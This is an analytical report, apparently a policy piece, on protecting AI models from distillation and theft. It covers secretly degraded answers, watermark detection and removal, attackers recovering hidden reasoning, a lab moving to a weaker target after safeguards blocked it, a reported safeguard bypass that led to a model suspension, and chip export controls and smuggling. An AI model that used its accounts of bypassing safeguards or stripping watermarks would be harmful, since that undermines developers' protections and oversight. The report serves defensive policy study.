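The NSA, CISA and FBI also advise companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. According to CyberInsider, a company could make the model reason less deeply or pass the request to a less capable model. The agencies recommend this only when the company is highly confident.

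Secretly giving a copier slightly worse answers has one advantage over banning it. The copier may spend weeks training on those answers before it notices, whereas after a ban it would know at once that it needed another account.

However, the agencies also say that distillers test answers for signs of such countermeasures. Honest customers are less likely to check. If a company altered the answers to 10,000 suspected accounts and was right about 95 per cent of them, 500 honest customers would get worse answers. A customer who is wrongly blocked can complain or go to a competitor, but one who receives bad code has no reason to suspect the company and may put the code into a product.

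A company that followed the agencies' advice would treat wrongly suspected customers much as dishonest resellers treat theirs when they secretly supply a cheaper model. Planting errors in the answers would be worse, since a customer might rely on them for a medical or financial decision. The company could avoid most of the unfairness by telling suspected customers that it had limited their service, but a copier would then know to look elsewhere.

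### Watermarks and fingerprints

A developer that fails to prevent copying may still be able to detect it. One way is to use a text watermark, a statistical pattern in a model's answers. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves, differently for each token, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the favoured tokens. A student model trained on enough of these answers picks up some of the same preference.

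If a suspected student writes N tokens and G of them come from the favoured half, the strength of the evidence is

z = (G − N/2) / √(N/4)

An unrelated model should score close to zero. Suppose the student chooses favoured tokens 52 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 tokens, its z-score is about 1.3, and an unrelated model would score at least that high about one time in ten. Over 10,000 tokens, its z-score is 4, which an unrelated model would reach about once in 30,000 tests. If further training weakened the preference to 50.5 per cent, the owner would need 160,000 tokens to be equally confident.

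In 2024 Sander and colleagues, some of them at Meta, showed that such traces can survive even when only 5 per cent of the student's training text is watermarked. The researchers needed access to the student's weights to get the false-alarm rate below one in 100,000. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so an American developer could often run this test.

The traces are also fairly easy to lose. Gu and colleagues at Stanford found in 2023 that further training on ordinary text could remove a watermark that a student model had learned. In 2025 Pan and colleagues removed inherited watermarks by rewriting the teacher's answers before training the student on them. A laboratory that rewrites answers to improve its training data might weaken a watermark unintentionally.

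A fingerprint works more like the invented street that a mapmaker adds to catch copyists. The developer gives its model distinctive answers to a few unlikely questions, then asks the suspected copy the same questions. The copy will give these answers only if its makers happened to collect them from the original. If the developer makes the answers common enough for copyists to collect reliably, ordinary customers will start to notice them.

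Neither method shows how the text reached the student model. A watermark in OpenAI's answers could have reached DeepSeek's model through ordinary web pages rather than through disguised accounts. A developer that used the teacher model only to grade its student's work might leave no trace, because a one-word verdict is too short to carry a watermark.

### Measured results

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) makes the most striking claim of success. The company wrote that early evidence suggested its new methods had reduced the data distillers harvested by "around 90 to 99 percent". The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that this was measured by the number of reasoning tokens extracted.

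The figure therefore does not cover ordinary answers, which can also train a student model, and it does not show how much weaker the copied models became. Nobody outside Anthropic has audited it. Anthropic also cannot count extraction it fails to notice, so the results would look better than they were if copiers found a new method.

The difference between a 90 and a 99 per cent cut in extraction matters a great deal. If a laboratory used to obtain 16 million reasoning transcripts, a 90 per cent cut would leave it with 1.6 million, twice the roughly 800,000 examples that DeepSeek needed for its experiment with a smaller model. A 99 per cent cut would leave it with 160,000, a fifth of what DeepSeek needed.

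OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, describes an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover the reasoning behind an earlier answer. They succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. When they targeted the reasoning behind the current answer, their success rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent, according to OKDIARIO.

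If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a copier would now need about 500 attempts to recover one piece of earlier reasoning, up from about two. At five cents an attempt, the price would rise from about nine cents to $25. But copiers look for a technique that works and then reuse it, as Anthropic saw when one laboratory tested 12,000 techniques. A low average success rate is much less reassuring if one technique works nearly every time and the company takes weeks to find it.

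Companies seem to be reacting faster. OpenAI fully stopped the July campaign on the 28th, four weeks after it began, while Anthropic now says it sometimes bans accounts within two hours. But the copiers have kept trying, and in November OpenAI was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week. Anthropic admits it does not know how long its new defences will keep working.

### Moving to a weaker target

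Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model and gave up because Fable's safeguards made the results worse. Zhipu's employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they thought had weaker protection. This is Anthropic's account alone, and Zhipu did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. If it is accurate, good safeguards can stop a capable laboratory from copying a particular model's skills.

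But they did not stop Zhipu from getting what it wanted. It used the other company's model to solve security challenges and Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. Zhipu later released GLM-5.3, which a US government centre assessed as the best open-weight model yet at cyber tasks, according to The Tribune. Nobody outside Zhipu knows how much of that skill came from distillation. But while Anthropic protected its best model, Zhipu used an older one, still on sale, for the same project. OpenAI says it is adding some of its newer protections to GPT-6 Astra, which should reduce this problem.

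Companies should share information mainly because a copier blocked by one provider can move to another. A copier that divides its requests among five providers may also look like a modest customer to each. The American agencies want model developers, cloud platforms and the services that resell access to compare what they see. OpenAI passed its July findings to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and to the government. OpenAI also acknowledged that versions of its models hosted by partners still lacked some of the protection it had added to its own service.

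ASIS International reports that a White House memorandum of April 2026 promised to send companies information about foreign distillation campaigns and help them coordinate. Uren answered the proposal to share information with "yawn". Lists of bad accounts go out of date quickly when copiers replace the accounts within hours. Information about techniques should stay useful for longer, since one company can test its own models against a method that has worked on another's.

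Companies also have commercial reasons not to cooperate fully. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, and a competitor with weaker controls could earn money from some of it. Sharing also makes mistakes more serious. If every provider relies on the same list, a customer whom one company wrongly accuses could lose access to all the leading models.

### Paying users and privacy

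Uren doubts that any of this will defeat the grey market, because it has enough paying users to reward anyone who gets around a new barrier. He expects the market to adjust to any restriction short of an outright ban. He argues that the temporary export controls on Anthropic's best models probably prevented distillation, but only by preventing nearly everyone from using the models.

His argument is stronger against identity checks than against hiding Claude's reasoning. A student who buys Claude through a transfer station wants help with an essay and does not need the full chain of thought, so the reseller can keep serving her even if its records become less useful to a laboratory. If those records then sell for less, the reseller may have to raise its prices. Anthropic could therefore reduce distillation considerably without closing the grey market, although the records would still contain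 Claude's ordinary answers.

Better monitoring requires companies to know more about their customers. Some businesses pay providers not to keep their conversations. Anthropic says researchers linked to hostile states have abused this option, and argues that it must retain some data to offer advanced biological capabilities safely. In one search of 30 days of activity associated with those states' institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

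That search shows how much a provider can learn from its records. Anthropic writes that researchers inadvertently disclose secrets to it and that this information has defensive value. Anthropic also shares some of its findings with the authorities. A European drug company that has never distilled a model might therefore reasonably hesitate to discuss an unpatented compound with Claude.

A company could limit the intrusion on its customers by asking for identity documents only when it sees other signs of resale, and by deleting them after the check. It could also delete conversations sooner than payment and connection records. Investigators who discovered a campaign months later would then have less evidence, but anyone who broke into the company would find fewer of its customers' secrets.

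## Export controls on chips

Chip controls limit what a rival can do with a copied model, while security and monitoring are meant to prevent the copying.

A rival can copy files and methods but not advanced chips. It needs chips to run a copied model, and many more to improve the model or train a successor. A government that limits a rival's access to chips therefore limits what the rival gains from copying, whether or not the rival respects intellectual property.

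How well this works depends on how many chips the copier needs, which varies enormously with what it wants to do.

### From one server to thousands

The H200, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes. A model with one terabyte of weights just fits, leaving 128 gigabytes to store data on each conversation in progress. The remaining space limits how many long tasks the server can handle at once. A thief could free another 500 gigabytes by compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter, with some loss of quality.

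A wealthy criminal gang could afford such a server. The Los Angeles Times article *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes an order for 27 servers with Nvidia's slightly older H100 chips at about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 per server.

To estimate what larger uses would take, suppose that one H200 server produces 2,000 tokens a second in total, an AI agent needs 50 tokens a second, and an ordinary chatbot user needs 20,000 tokens a day. These figures are invented, and a real service would need spare capacity for busy hours.

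| Use of the stolen model | Servers | H200 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 40 agents | 1 | 8 |
| 10,000 agents | 250 | 2,000 |
| A chatbot for 10 million people | About 1,160 | About 9,300 |
| 1 million agents | 25,000 | 200,000 |

Once a state has stolen a model's weights, chip controls cannot prevent it from using the model dangerously on a small scale. An intelligence service that wants forty agents to look for flaws in a power company's software needs one server with eight chips, and no export control can reliably keep so few chips out of a country. Controls could stop a state from running a million agents across its economy, or at least force it to divert chips from other uses. They could also slow its work on a successor to the stolen model, since training a frontier model takes thousands of chips or more running together for weeks or months.

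### What needs a licence

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The rules measure a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × M × b

M is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second, and b is the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 or H200 performs about 495 trillion such operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800.

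Since 2023 the strictest category has covered data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if they have enough performance for their area. The second test is meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match one restricted chip, according to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023).

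Total processing performance (TPP), a measure that US export controls use to restrict chips, does not count memory, which matters a lot for running a finished model. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with these controls. It was much slower than the H100 at the arithmetic used in training, but it had more memory. Export controls can therefore slow a rival state's training and still leave that state well equipped to run somebody else's model.

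The US government has changed its policy on chip sales to China several times. In April 2025 it required licences to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge. In August it agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips in China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025) reports. In December President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the much more powerful H200.

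The formal rule followed in January 2026. Under it, the Commerce Department reviews each licence application instead of presuming it will refuse. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include a 25 per cent tariff, independent testing in the United States and a cap on shipments to China of half the number sold to American customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. In the invented example above, that many H200s could run more than four million agents.

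None of the approved chips had shipped by then, partly because Beijing was reluctant to let them in. Chinese officials wanted companies to buy domestic chips. They also reportedly worried about hidden vulnerabilities because the H200s had to pass through American territory, as Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* notes. Nvidia did sell $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October. But about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, and in November Nvidia said, without explaining why, that it had stopped shipping them.

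For much of 2026, the Chinese government was itself limiting the country's supply of H200s. But several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 of them, according to Financial Express. That is slightly more than the number required in the example to serve a stolen model to ten million people. The controls would not have stopped a company from using its chips this way, though it would have had few left for its own models.

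### Renting chips abroad

A company can also rent time on a chip in another country instead of importing it. After the Commerce Department tightened its rules in October 2023, data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and neighbouring countries bought large numbers of advanced chips, and Chinese companies rented time on them. The 2023 rule covered exports "for an entity" with headquarters in China, which many companies took to include customers who bought chips but not those who rented them.

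A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H200s, or 95 servers, would exceed this limit. The supplier must find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre refuses to say, the Commerce Department will normally presume the supplier knew.

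The rule also requires licences for most sales of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. Some buyers are exempt, including American companies in all of these countries except the Emirates. Data centres already renting more than the limit to Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

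The limit is better suited to preventing training than the use of a finished model. Chips that train a model together have to exchange data constantly, so they need to be in one place or closely connected, and the rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres. Separate copies of a finished model don't need to communicate. In the example, a company could run 3,760 agents on 94 servers, just below the limit, and might be able to repeat this in other data centres. Regulators could argue that sharing work between the sites linked them. The company also couldn't be the main user of any one data centre, which the department says the 2023 rule already forbids.

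A thief might be wary of renting chips, because it would have to put the stolen weights on someone else's machines, where the host or an American investigator might discover them. Rented chips are more useful to a company that distils, because the student model doesn't necessarily contain evidence of where its training data came from.

The new rule does not cover computing rented inside the United States, because the chips have not left the country. The rule may also be vulnerable in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department used to say its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing power. The department had also supported a bill to give it authority to regulate that service, which suggests it once doubted that it already had this authority.

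Congress may go further. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied successfully to keep a bill giving American buyers priority for AI chips out of the annual defence bill. In early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to put three tougher measures into the next defence bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The AI Overwatch Act would block, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line, which is one generation ahead of the H200. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. The Match Act would restrict the machines that China needs to make its own chips, and the Chip Security Act would require ways to track chips sent abroad. None of the three had become law by then.

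### Smuggling

Export and rental rules don't stop a smuggler willing to lie about where the chips are going. In October 2025, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, according to the US Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The Cipher Brief reports that more than $50 million in transfers from China funded the operation. At $280,000 a server, $160 million would buy about 570 servers, enough for more than 22,000 agents in the example, though some of the chips never reached China.

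Prosecutors have since described larger schemes. In late September 2026 they charged Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company, with smuggling more than $300 million of hardware. They say he told manufacturers that his customers were in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, then sent the servers to China. The indictment alleges that he sold servers to the Chinese government itself. In the other cases the customers were mostly companies, or the public accounts do not identify them.

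The most elaborate case concerns people linked to Super Micro, an American server maker. Prosecutors say a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and the conspirators sent at least $510 million of them to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. According to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, they allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers and used a hair dryer to move the serial-number stickers to deceive a government inspector. One broker has pleaded guilty, a co-founder of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty, and a third man is a fugitive. Super Micro is not a defendant and denies knowing of the scheme.

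Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, has attracted the most attention but has not been charged. It imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to a Bloomberg estimate in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. American authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether it diverted chips to China. In October 2026, *The New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. China called the accusation groundless, and Jensen Huang told the Senate he did not believe it.

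On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies, including a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, on the Entity List. Megaspeed says it obeys American export law, and Alibaba says its subsidiary never diverted restricted chips. The subsidiary had paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity in South-East Asia, according to a source quoted in The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*. Renting out capacity would explain why Megaspeed needed so much hardware even if no chips were diverted, so the $4.6 billion is not an estimate of how much was smuggled.

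Jensen Huang conceded in December that smugglers had taken Nvidia's chips to China. A year earlier, he had said the company had found no diversion. According to the Associated Press' *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026), he told senators that Nvidia had tried to inspect its shipments to Megaspeed but "got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes".

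Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled into China are very uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000. Adding up the criminal cases would not give a better figure, because they leave out smugglers who escaped notice and their totals include purchases and attempts as well as deliveries.

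If the median is about right, the chips smuggled in a single year could have run 700,000 agents in the example. The real number would be lower, because smuggled chips are scattered among many buyers. Nvidia does not repair them, and a spokesman quoted in Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* called building a data centre from them difficult and risky. These problems hinder training a model more than running a stolen one, which needs only eight working chips in one place.

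The penalties for smuggling chips are modest compared with the sums involved. In June 2026 a court in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). Longer sentences might deter smugglers, who usually want money, but they would not deter a foreign government that buys from them.

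### Checking where a chip is

Sellers often lose track of a chip once a customer has it, and a location check is meant to fix that. In one common proposal, a trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into it and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways. A reply that takes t milliseconds therefore shows that the chip is at most

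d = 100t kilometres away

A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Shanghai would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A smuggler can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away than it is, but cannot make it seem nearer.

This kind of check would have exposed the dummy servers in the Super Micro case, because an empty chassis has no key to sign with. It would also reduce the need for inspectors to visit warehouses and read labels.

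However, it works only when the chip is connected. Jensen Huang told the Senate that chips can spend weeks or months in boxes before a data centre installs them. By the time one fails to report, it may already be in China, and the seller would know only that it was missing. An intelligence service could also run a stolen model on chips with no outside connection. The government could require chips to stop working unless they reported regularly, but then a network fault or a hacker might shut down an honest customer's data centre. A remote off switch would also confirm Beijing's suspicions about American chips.

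Timing is also imprecise because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route, and an uncertainty of 5 milliseconds is equivalent to 500 kilometres. The check can distinguish Singapore from Shanghai but not Hong Kong from Shenzhen. Someone who managed to extract the secret key could let a computer in Malaysia answer for a chip in China. The method also does not show who is using a chip, so it would not detect a Chinese company renting chips in an approved country.

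Nvidia and other companies had argued, through an industry group, that tracking was untested and perhaps technically infeasible. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia said it would require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to install software called Fleet Intelligence, which can report the location of their chips for government audits. The software should help with customers who want to comply. Its value against determined smugglers depends on whether they can falsify its reports, and nobody has published an independent test.

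### Two ways to read distillation

Critics and supporters of chip controls both cite the distillation campaigns as evidence. Critics say distillation shows that the controls are failing, because a laboratory that can buy a rival's answers needs less computing power to reach the same level. By 2026 Kimi K3 was only five points behind Claude Fable 5 on the Epoch index. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company stood to gain from lifting the restrictions, also argued in 2025 that they had not slowed China, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025).

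Supporters of export controls reply that Chinese companies copy because they lack the chips to do all the work themselves. Anthropic, which campaigns for tighter controls, argued in February 2026 that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips. It said that people who cite Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed overlook how much of that progress came from American models.

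The campaigns do not show which side is right. Distillation costs so little that a laboratory with all the chips it wanted would still have reason to do it. If a shortage of chips were the main cause, laboratories with more chips should copy less. Anthropic attributed by far the most exchanges in its September report to Alibaba, one of China's largest cloud companies, which presumably has more computing power than DeepSeek or Zhipu. But Alibaba also has more products to improve, and it may still have less computing power than it wants.

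Both readings could be partly correct, as a simple calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a rival would have 80 units of computing power without controls and has 20 with them, and that copying doubles what it can achieve with each unit.

| | Without copying | With copying |
|---|---|---|
| No chip controls | 80 | 160 |
| Chip controls | 20 | 40 |

Under controls, copying takes the rival from 20 units to 40, which makes up for part of its loss, as the critics point out. If the rival could buy chips freely, copying would take it from 80 to 160. The controls therefore cut the gain from copying from 80 units to 20, which supports the other side.

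Export controls can give a rival more or less reason to copy, depending on what it needs. If every unit is worth the same to it, controls make copying less attractive. But suppose its army needs a model that takes 40 units to build, and controls prevent the rival from building it honestly. Copying is then the only way to build it. Controls can therefore make a government more determined to copy even though they reduce what copying yields.

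### Do controls encourage theft and domestic chipmaking?

There is some evidence that export controls encourage copying and theft. The Stasi collected more Western technology after the embargo on East Germany tightened in the 1980s. The American agencies say the distillation campaigns began in late 2024, two years after the first chip controls. But before 2023 there were few commercial language models worth distilling, so the campaigns might have begun at about the same time without any controls.

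The partial reopening of H200 sales in 2026 is only a weak test of whether lawful access to chips reduces copying. Anthropic reported much more distillation that summer than in February, so the prospect of lawful chips did not obviously reduce copying. But few of the approved chips had arrived by then, and better detection may explain part of the increase. A laboratory that received more chips might also use them to train on more copied answers.

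The effect on chipmaking is easier to see. Chinese companies have worked harder on their own AI chips since 2022, and Huawei's Ascend 910C is increasingly serviceable but remains behind Nvidia's products, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Moore Threads, a Chinese chip designer, raised 8 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion) when it listed in Shanghai in December 2025, and its shares rose about 500 per cent on the first day. Share prices reflect investors' expectations, which may be very different from how many good chips a factory can produce.

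Some American officials hoped that selling China the H200 would make it less eager to make its own chips, while still keeping the best chips out of its reach. Beijing held back imports and considered requiring companies to buy domestic chips in order to get foreign ones, which suggests that the American approach came too late or was never likely to work. China had wanted to make its own chips before 2022, but the controls gave it a much stronger reason not to depend on American suppliers. The repeated policy changes since then are unlikely to have restored its trust.

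Chinese-made chips evidently do not yet meet the country's needs. If enough good chips had been available in China, Alibaba's subsidiary would have had little reason to pay billions for foreign computing capacity, and smugglers would have had fewer customers. The Cipher Brief cites reports that DeepSeek was training its next model on thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips, although Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of the fake data centres through which the chips had supposedly passed.

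How quickly China can catch up depends partly on controls further up the supply chain. Its chip factories still buy foreign machines, and the Dutch company ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China. The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have their own designs manufactured abroad. These measures would reduce the main long-term drawback of restricting chips if they work, but the drawback will be greater if they are evaded as widely as the controls on chips.

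Suppose China would need ten years to become self-sufficient in AI chips if it could buy American ones freely, and seven if it could not. Controls would keep it short of chips for up to seven years, but the United States would lose its influence over the supply three years sooner. Someone who expects the next few years of AI to be decisive would accept that trade-off, but might not if they expected the contest to last decades. The early years matter more for a stolen model, because it loses most of its value within months and the thief can run it only on the chips available at the time.

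## Export controls on models and on access to them

A government can also require a developer to get a licence before sending a trained model abroad or letting foreigners use it. This rule binds the developer, which usually intends to obey the law, but it does not stop a foreign intelligence service from breaking into the developer's network and stealing the model.

The rule can still prevent voluntary transfers. Without it, an American company could lawfully put its weights in a badly guarded data centre abroad or sell them to a foreign buyer. A government can also grant a licence on condition that the foreign data centre meets security standards, which makes theft harder.

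A licence rule also gives prosecutors another possible charge. The espionage charges against Linwei Ding failed for lack of evidence that he meant his theft to benefit the Chinese government. If an engineer sends controlled weights to Shanghai without a licence, prosecutors don't have to show whom he meant to benefit, but they do have to show that he knew he was breaking the law.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

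The United States adopted a rule of this kind in the last days of the Biden administration. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), added a control on the weights of advanced closed models, whose developers do not release the weights. BIS is the Commerce Department agency that controls exports of technology with both civilian and military uses.

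The control applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is

C = 6ND

N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. A model that uses one trillion parameters for each token would therefore reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. That training would take roughly 100 days on 29,000 Nvidia H200 chips running at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

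A developer can easily check whether it has crossed such a threshold, but computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. If algorithms kept improving at the rate RAND reported, a developer could reach the same performance two years later with an eighth of the computing power, and the new model would fall below the threshold.

The rule exempted open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one. Requiring a licence for those closed models would achieve little, because anyone could download a more powerful open one.

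It also applied to some models that foreign companies trained on rented American computers. Earlier chip rules had not covered rented computing, and National Law Review describes the control on weights as an attempt to close that gap. A Chinese company that trained a sufficiently large closed model in an American data centre would have needed a licence to send the weights to China. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that cloud providers risked liability for helping a customer break the rule, and should ask such customers whether they intended to export their models. The rule also set security requirements for approved foreign data centres, though some requirements were not due to apply until January 2026.

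Nobody ever had to comply with the control on weights. On 13 May 2025, two days before compliance was due to begin, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the requirements "would have stifled American innovation". BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal repeal and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

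The announcement ended enforcement of the control on weights but did not repeal it. After a senator asked about the rule in November 2025, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that it was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the office also considered the order not to enforce the rule to be a rule itself, of the kind agencies must submit to Congress.

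### The restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The next control applied to one company, Anthropic. Its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and Mythos 5 to a limited group with some of those safeguards removed, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

On the evening of 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice that BIS uses to impose an immediate licence requirement on a company for a particular kind of export. The Commerce Department had often used these letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. This one required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model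 to any foreign national, anywhere in the world. It threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice. It shut both models off for everyone within hours, though its other models stayed available.

The letter named the models rather than their weights. It covered sending a model out of the country and "release of the model" to a foreign national. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) interprets the letter as treating use over the internet as a release. On that reading, the department controlled both the model and access to it, even though an ordinary user never receives the weights.

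Lutnick gave no reason in the letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It also says the company had seen the technique find a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a much graver account from David Sacks, the former White House adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the bypass could give users a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Neither account mentions theft or distillation.

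On 26 June, Lutnick allowed approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. The restrictions on Fable 5 remained, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to restore the restrictions.

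The department cited two provisions that were a poor match for what it did. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other concerns exports that might reach the military intelligence services of particular countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some basis for worrying about those services. But the letter also applied to people with no apparent link to them, such as a Canadian accountant, and Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds.

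Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, raised the issue of fairness in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked whether other models had the same abilities, whether the department had tested them all by the same standard, and whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* cites tests in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyber attack in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in three. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, and Mythos Preview was older than Mythos 5, but the result suggests that at least one other company had a model of this kind.

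The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, and OpenAI agreed without a formal order. This weakens the suspicion that officials were only punishing Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court, but it does not resolve the complaint that nobody outside the government knew what standard a model had to meet.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he said these letters did not need the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. In early June the president had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government new models before release. Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part, which puts pressure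 on them to do so.

### Foreign staff

If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, American law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. For example, a company in California that shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer on a temporary work visa has legally exported them to India. Whether the company needs a licence depends on the technology and the country. American citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals.

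An export control on weights alone would mainly affect an AI laboratory's foreign employees who handle the files. A laboratory that lets most staff use its models only through a narrow interface, as a precaution against theft, would need fewer licences. The June letter also covered foreign employees who only typed questions into a model. Rozenshtein points out that even a control limited to weights might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

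*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) says that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born, and concludes that the order locked most of the laboratories' own engineers out of their models. The figure doesn't support that conclusion, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents. Still, enough of them could be on temporary visas for the order to disrupt a laboratory badly.

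A foreign employee could also receive controlled information from a model's answers. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests in which models from four American developers all produced restricted military information in at least one category. The testers asked plain questions without trying to defeat any safeguards, but they did not build anything to check whether the answers were right. The risk is probably greater with models that a laboratory uses internally, because they may have fewer safeguards than the public versions.

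The article recommends technology control plans, which universities and defence companies already use. Under such a plan, a laboratory would record how employees use its internal models, screen those with access, train them in the rules and audit the results. The usage records would also help it investigate a theft, so part of the spending would go towards security it needs anyway.

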